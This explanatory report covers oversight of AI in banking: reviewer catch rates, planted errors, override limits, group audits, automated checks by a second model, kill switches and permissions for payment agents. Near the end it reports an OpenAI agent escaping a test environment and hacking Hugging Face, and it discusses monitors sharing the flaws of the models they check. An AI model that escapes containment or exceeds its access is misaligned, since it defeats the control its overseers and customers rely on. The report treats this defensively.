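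The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna started recruiting human agents again so that customers could always speak to one, but it kept the assistant for most of the work.

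Both firms misjudged how much customers still needed staff and found out within about fifteen months. Neither published figures on how many errors customers got corrected before, during or after the cuts. More staff on the phones may shorten the queue without giving anyone the power to reverse a decision. If the agent who answers Ruth's call can see only the refusal letter she already has, speaking to a person brings her no closer to a correction.

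### Why complaints undercount harm

Complaint totals exclude everyone who dropped out at an earlier step. Cigna, for example, expected few patients to appeal its batch denials. People are also less likely to complain about a small loss, even when thousands of others share it, as with Betterment's less frequent scanning.

Complaint counts can therefore make a worse firm look better. Suppose one bank wrongly blocks 100 payments and 20% of the customers complain. A second bank charges 400 borrowers too much interest because of an error in its model, and 3% notice and complain. The first bank receives 20 complaints and the second only 12, although the second has harmed four times as many people.

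The American totals are also inflated. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The agency blamed abuse by social media influencers and by credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge entries on their credit reports. Complaints from these firms may not involve real errors. The increase is therefore poor evidence that automated decisions got worse, and the total does not show how many complaints were about such decisions.

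Outsiders will also find it harder to learn whether customers spot and correct errors. By August 2026 the CFPB had stopped publishing complaint narratives, which are customers' own accounts of what happened, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026). Researchers could search those narratives for mentions of a chatbot or an unexplained refusal.

Even a few complaints can still reveal a fault if it affects many people in the same way. If 600 customers suffer the same error and each independently has only a 1% chance of complaining, the chance that at least one will complain is 1 − 0.99^600, or about 99.8%. This is roughly how Betterment's fault with joint trust accounts came to light. But years passed before the inquiry, and the other clients could not ask for compensation for a loss nobody had told them about.

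## Ways of arranging oversight so that it catches more errors

Betterment's fault with joint trust accounts lasted more than two and a half years, until a client's question exposed it. Engineers could have found it much sooner by comparing the number of accounts with tax-loss harvesting switched on to the number the software was scanning. Firms can choose among several such designs, some of which change what a reviewer does and some of which work without a reviewer.

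In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a list of oversight practices for consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The list is not binding, and it describes what firms do without measuring how many errors each practice catches. Other evidence comes from the lending studies, and some oversight designs come from outside finance.

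| Design | Failure it addresses | Testing in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Refer doubtful or high-stakes cases | Too little time for each case | Partial: Khoei compared automated decisions with analysts' |
| Judge before seeing the output | Anchoring on the output | Yang and colleagues used this order but did not compare it with the usual one |
| Limit overrides and record reasons | Needless or inconsistent changes | Costello and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on limits |
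| Plant known errors | Boredom, and an unknown catch rate | Consultant's advice to banks; airports use the method |
| Audit outcomes by customer group | Patterns that no single file reveals | Researchers and regulators use it to find bias; its effect on harm is unclear |
| Check language models automatically | More text than staff can read | FSB describes the practice without test results |
| Halt the system | Errors that multiply quickly | Familiar from algorithmic trading |

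### Sending people the doubtful and costly cases

An underwriter with 72 seconds for each file cannot examine them all properly. The lender could let the model decide the clear cases and send her those near the cut-off, where a slightly different score would reverse the decision. If she catches 60% of errors but wrongly changes 4% of correct decisions, reviewing all 10,000 files raises the number of errors from 300 to 508. If 2,000 of those files are near the cut-off and contain 200 of the errors, reviewing only those at the same rates would lower the total from 300 to 252.

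| Files | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 near the cut-off | 200 | 120 | 72 | 152 |
| 8,000 others | 100 | 60 | 316 | 356 |

If the reviewer checks only the 2,000 files near the cut-off, she has six minutes for each, and the lender ends up with 252 errors, 152 in those files and 100 in the files she doesn't see. Given how often she catches the model's errors and how often she overturns its correct decisions, her review reduces errors only where the model is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. The model is wrong in 10% of the files near the cut-off and 1.25% of the rest.

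The calculation assumes that she is as good at hard cases as at easy ones. Khoei's analysts at least matched the software on the cases it referred to them, but Jansen's underwriters did worst on complex loans. The lender should therefore refer only doubtful cases where a person can find facts the model lacks. It should also have someone check a random sample of the other 8,000 files, because otherwise nobody will see the model's most confident mistakes.

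Whether staff catch a chatbot's errors depends a lot on what triggers a referral to them. The FSB gives the example of a chatbot that alerts staff when software detects frustration in a customer's messages. That alert would not have helped Ruth, who believed what the chatbot told her about her fixed-term account and had no reason to be frustrated. A trigger based on the subject, such as one that refers any question about withdrawing money early, would have sent her to a person.

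Firms can also misjudge how much harm an error can do. Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the form of oversight to the level of risk, and they class fraud detection as needing only monitoring and occasional intervention. That may be enough when a bank holds a £20 payment for an hour, but it is much too little when a bank freezes all of a customer's accounts for two weeks, as Wells Fargo did.

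### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. To prevent this, the bank can hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Similarly, in many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each scan, often independently.

Yang's bankers made their own judgments before seeing the ratings. No group saw the ratings first, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging first made the bankers better reviewers.

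The clearer benefit is that the bank has a record of the underwriter's first answer. Suppose that in 100 files she was right at first and the model was wrong, and she switched to the model's answer in 40 of them. The bank then knows that those 40 errors came from giving up a correct answer, so training her to analyse files better would not address them.

If an underwriter judges each file before seeing the model's score, she has to assess every file from scratch, which loses most of the time the model saves. A bank could instead hide the score on one file in twenty. For an underwriter with 400 files a day, that is 20 files, or 100 minutes' work at five minutes each.

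### Limiting overrides and recording reasons

Limits on how far reviewers can change a decision are meant to reduce the harm they do by making needless changes or favouring people they like. The best evidence is an experiment by Costello and colleagues, which showed that some discretion within a range helped, though it did not compare a narrow range with a wide one. The loan officers in Chen's study could change any term, and a cap on how much they could add to a loan might have prevented some of their worst losses.

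A lender can limit the number of overrides on yes-or-no decisions, which have no range to restrict. If all errors do equal harm, a change helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The underwriter who reviewed all 10,000 files made 568 changes, and only 180 (32%) were right. Suppose she may make only 150 changes and picks the ones she is surest about. If 90 are right and 60 are wrong, the number of errors falls from 300 to 270.

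A quota works only if the reviewer is more often right when she feels sure. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, suggests having reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking an output. High confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency, and would also mean a quota won't help.

A quota on overrides can do harm when the model starts to fail. If a pandemic makes hundreds of automated approvals unsafe, an underwriter who has used up her overrides in the first week cannot stop the rest. Reaching the limit should therefore prompt an investigation of the model.

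Recorded reasons also help with later cases. The FSB recommends that firms analyse when staff override a system and use the results to improve both the system and the review. If several underwriters write that applicants missed payments while in hospital, the lender can add a question about illness to the application form. However, if only overrides need a written reason, agreeing with the system takes less work than overriding it. The lender can reduce the temptation to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the underwriter agreed.

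### Planting known errors

With any of these designs, a firm still doesn't know how many errors its reviewers miss. Airports face the same problem with baggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, so software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Coney recommends that firms likewise add errors to AI outputs periodically, track which ones reviewers detect, and share the results anonymously with the team.

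A bank might take files with known correct answers, alter the model's output and put the files in the review queue. If reviewers find 32 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 64%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 50), or about 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly 51% to 77%.

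The bank can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of errors like these, so it should not tell customers that they catch nearly all of them. It can't yet tell whether the reviewers catch half or three-quarters, and it can't detect a modest improvement. If they find 37 of 50 after a training course, the rate has risen by 10 points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 28. Halving the width of the original interval would take 200 planted errors.

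The result also depends on which errors the bank plants. Suppose 30 of the 50 planted errors were obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, and 20 were omissions, such as a letter that leaves out the early-withdrawal penalty.

| Planted error | Planted | Found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Omission | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 32 | 64% |

If reviewers catch 93% of other errors but only 20% of omissions, and four in five of the system's real errors are omissions, the catch rate in daily work is closer to 35% (0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 20%). The best errors to plant are therefore copies of real ones from complaints and audits. Coney also recommends auditing outputs for errors that reviewers missed and working out why they missed them.

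To judge whether review is worthwhile, the bank also needs the false override rate, which it can measure on outputs it has verified as correct. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of these and catch 64% of errors, review reduces errors only when the model is wrong more than 3% of the time (0.02/0.66). This threshold is 3.8% at the low end of the catch rate's interval and 2.5% at the high end. So if the model is wrong 1% of the time, the bank can be fairly confident that review adds errors, even with an imprecise catch rate. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, the bank needs a larger test to tell whether review helps.

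Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. An underwriter who sees one real error every five weeks would see eleven errors in that time if the bank planted two a week. But the bank would then be measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch when they expect tests, and that share could fall if the tests stop.

The main risk is that a planted error reaches a customer, so the bank needs a separate check after the reviewer signs. Otherwise, Ruth could lose a loan because of a test. Staff may also resent what feels like a trap, which is one reason to share results anonymously. On the other hand, the FSB wants reviewers to have the incentive, ability and authority to intervene, and suggests performance measures that reward the quality of their oversight. A firm has to measure that quality before it can reward it, and planted errors are one way to do so.

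### Auditing outcomes by customer group

Even a perfect reviewer of single files could overlook discrimination. In the European experiment with bankers and human resources staff, researchers found bias by comparing thousands of choices, because no single choice between two borrowers revealed it. A bank can do the same by having a small team re-examine a sample of refusals every month, with more time for each case than the underwriters had, and compare error rates between groups.

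The sample has to include enough people from small groups. If the bank audits 400 refusals at random and one group accounts for 5% of them, it will see about 20 of that group's files. Even if 12% of the group's refusals are wrong, the bank will find only two or three. If it instead audits 200 files from that group and 200 from other applicants, it might find 24 wrong refusals in the group and 12 among the others. With samples of that size, the gap between 12% and 6% is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

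An auditor can discover that an applicant's income was wrong or that a rule ignored something important, but cannot discover whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. The bank may also lack data on customers' ethnicity, and the FSB notes that bias is harder to detect when a firm has no access to the data behind a model it bought.

Earnest agreed to annual fairness tests as part of its settlement. This shows that a regulator thought the tests useful, but not that they reduce harm, which they do only if the firm acts on the results. Some lenders may prefer not to test, because a lender that finds a disparity and changes nothing has documented its own neglect.

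### Automated checks on language models

A bank's chatbot may write more in an hour than its staff could read in a week, so software has to do much of the checking. The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any answer about early withdrawal from a fixed-term account unless it mentions the ninety-day penalty. A more flexible check gives a second language model the answer and the product terms and asks it to list contradictions and omissions. The FSB calls it "AI-in-the-loop" when software monitors outputs and alerts staff. It expects firms to need such arrangements as their uses of AI multiply.

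Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the checking model catches 90% of the wrong ones. If the two models' errors are independent, only 20 wrong answers reach customers. But if half of the wrong answers come from a flaw that both models share, the checker will miss those 100 and 10% of the other 100, so 110 reach customers. If the checker also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct answers, staff must deal with 490 false alarms.

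Firms across the industry could make the same mistakes. *Response to Consultation*, which the consultancy MSP Advisory submitted to the FSB, warns of "correlated control failure" because firms may depend on a few common tools to check their AI, just as they depend on a few common models. A bank can reduce the risk by using a different developer's model as the checker and by relying on fixed rules for the most important facts.

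The FSB also recommends that people spot-check outputs to confirm that they stay consistent over time, because small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a language model's answer. A useful test is to ask about the same penalty in fifty ways, including ways that confused customers would ask.

### The power to halt the system

Some errors spread too fast for reviewers to correct one at a time. A payment system that blocked every transfer to a large landlord could leave thousands of tenants with unpaid rent within hours. The FSB describes "kill switches" that range from a complete shutdown, as in algorithmic trading, to a gradual handover from software to staff.

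Stopping a system can also hurt customers. For every million payments, turning off the fraud model described in the first section would spare about 1,000 customers a wrongly blocked payment but let 90 frauds through. A bank therefore needs a fallback, such as holding only large payments to new recipients, and enough trained staff to run it. Khoei's lenders reduced automation only slightly when their models failed, possibly because they lacked a fallback or the staff to run one.

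Someone must also recognise when to stop the system. Wells Fargo's staff noticed the error in their mortgage tool in 2013 but concluded that it did no harm, so an off switch would have made no difference. Triggers set in advance leave less to judgment. For example, a bank could pause automated refusals if their number doubles in a day, and resume them only after someone who didn't build the model has examined a sample of them.

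Stopping a model usually costs least before launch. The FSB reports that a large international bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because it did not consistently outperform the existing model in tests.

### When an agent acts and the customer observes

Ruth's savings agent moves her money within limits she has set, and she sees the results afterwards in a log. People can't review every action when agents handle transactions on a large scale, so most of the protection has to be in place before the agent acts. Mills reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026. Checking them at ten seconds each would have taken more than 8,000 people working a forty-hour week.

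Mills lists six building blocks for what he calls agentic finance. Each corresponds to something Ruth's bank needs to settle when her agent asks to move £5,000.

| Building block | What the bank needs to settle |
|---|---|
| Data | Does the agent know Ruth's plans and the account's actual terms? |
| Identity | Whose agent is this, and is it genuine? |
| Authorisation and delegation | Did Ruth permit this transfer, and is her permission still valid? |
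| Payments | Can the payment system accept approval given in advance? |
| Liability | Who compensates Ruth if the transfer was a mistake? |
| Supervision and audit | Can others reconstruct what the agent did, and on whose authority? |

Several of these are missing in the United Kingdom. It has no register of agent operators, so a bank may be unable to tell Ruth's agent from an impostor. Existing consent for sharing bank data is designed for a person who clicks "approve", so it does not suit an agent that acts days or weeks later. Technology and payment companies are developing their own verification methods, which don't work with one another, so Ruth might withdraw permission on one platform while it remains valid on another. Mills recommends that the FCA develop common standards for agents through its work on open finance, which aims to let customers share data from all their financial products.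 He accepts that agents may spread before those standards are ready.

Permissions should state what the agent may do, up to what amount and for how long, and Ruth must be able to revoke them. The FSB's suggestions include requiring human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, and giving agents no direct access to payment systems. A limit on single transactions is not enough, because an agent that needs approval above £1,000 could move £14,850 without it in fifteen transfers of £990. If Ruth also sets a monthly limit of £2,000, she can lose at most that much in a month.

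Limits on amounts don't address whether Ruth can get the money back. Moving £2,000 between her own easy-access accounts is simple to undo, while locking £500 away for two years may not be. The agent could do the first without asking but need her approval for the second. A 24-hour delay on payments to other people would give Ruth a chance to stop a mistaken payment instead of only reading about it afterwards, though she would have to accept slower payments.

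The final version of the FSB's guidance, published on 15 October 2026, goes further. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning, that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A permission that was safe when granted may therefore become too broad, which is a good reason for it to expire.

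CNA also mentions an incident in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A bank needs to be able to cut off an agent's access to accounts from outside the agent, rather than rely on it to obey an instruction to stop.

The activity record matters most after something goes wrong. Mills distinguishes goal data (what the customer wants), observation data (what the agent can see about products and her finances) and outcome data (what happened). A log containing all three could help to show who was at fault if the agent locks away Ruth's deposit for the flat:

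- If the goal data omitted the flat, either Ruth never mentioned it or the app never asked.
- If the observation data left out the penalty, whoever supplied the product terms may be responsible.
- If both were correct, the fault probably lies in the agent.

Finding the fault doesn't ensure that anyone compensates Ruth. Mills predicts that a bank unsure who is liable for an outside agent's mistakes will ask the customer to confirm every step, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Foveal Risk Advisory, a consultancy, objected that the FSB's draft treated human oversight as an internal control and left out what happens to consumers' payment rights when an agent acts. The objection is sound, because a firm could monitor its agents carefully, keep perfect logs, and still leave the loss with the customer.

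### AI-enabled supervision by the regulator

A regulator that collects complaint figures from many banks can detect problems that look too small for any one bank to investigate. Suppose 40 banks use the same language model, and each normally receives 20 complaints a month about wrong information. The developer then updates the model, and complaints rise to 26 per bank. Monthly totals around 20 typically vary by four or five, so six more complaints would not worry any single bank. Across all 40 banks, the total rises by 240, from 800 to 1,040. If complaints arise independently, a total of 800 typically varies by only about 28, so the regulator would see immediately that something had changed.

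Mills recommends that the FCA build AI tools to find such patterns in near real time, using data on complaints, prices and customer outcomes. He would also have AI sort firms' submissions, test their evidence against the FCA's expectations and draft requests for information. Supervisors would approve significant actions and keep responsibility for judgment and enforcement, rather than only observing while the AI acts.

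The proposal is untested, and it depends on firms supplying more timely and structured data, which will be harder for small firms. The proposal also puts supervisors in the same position as the underwriters. An official who approves hundreds of findings prepared by AI may stop reading them carefully, so the FCA would need to plant errors in its own queue. Mills says that the FCA's use of AI should meet the standards it expects of firms.

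### The case against relying on individual reviewers

Green proposed that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, should be the main safeguard, and the evidence on catch rates makes that attractive for banks. At 72 seconds a file, reviewing 10,000 loans takes 200 hours. The most successful reviewer in the earlier comparison, who changed few decisions, reduced errors from 300 to 269. If 100 of the 300 errors come from one faulty rule, an engineer who spends a week finding and correcting it removes more than three times as many, and the correction also protects every later applicant. Boredom doesn't make audits and automated checks less reliable, although it can affect the people who read their results.

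One objection to monitoring only the system as a whole is that it can miss an individual applicant's circumstances. Suppose a bank's model refuses Ruth credit because she missed payments while she was in hospital. Her payment record is accurate, the model weighs it as designed, and applicants with similar records may well default more often, so an audit by customer group would find nothing unusual. If the bank re-examines one refusal in fifty, it probably won't review hers, and even if it does, an auditor who reads only the file won't learn that she was in hospital.

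A reviewer who signs 400 files a day won't learn what a refused applicant could have explained. Applicants need someone who will hear from them and can change the decision. The FSB calls this "contestability" and counts it as a form of human oversight. A bank could take much of the time its underwriters spend approving routine files and give it to applicants who have something to add. It could also invite all refused applicants to explain, so that the burden of starting an appeal doesn't fall entirely on them. The hours saved on 10,000 routine files would be enough for 400 half-hour conversations.
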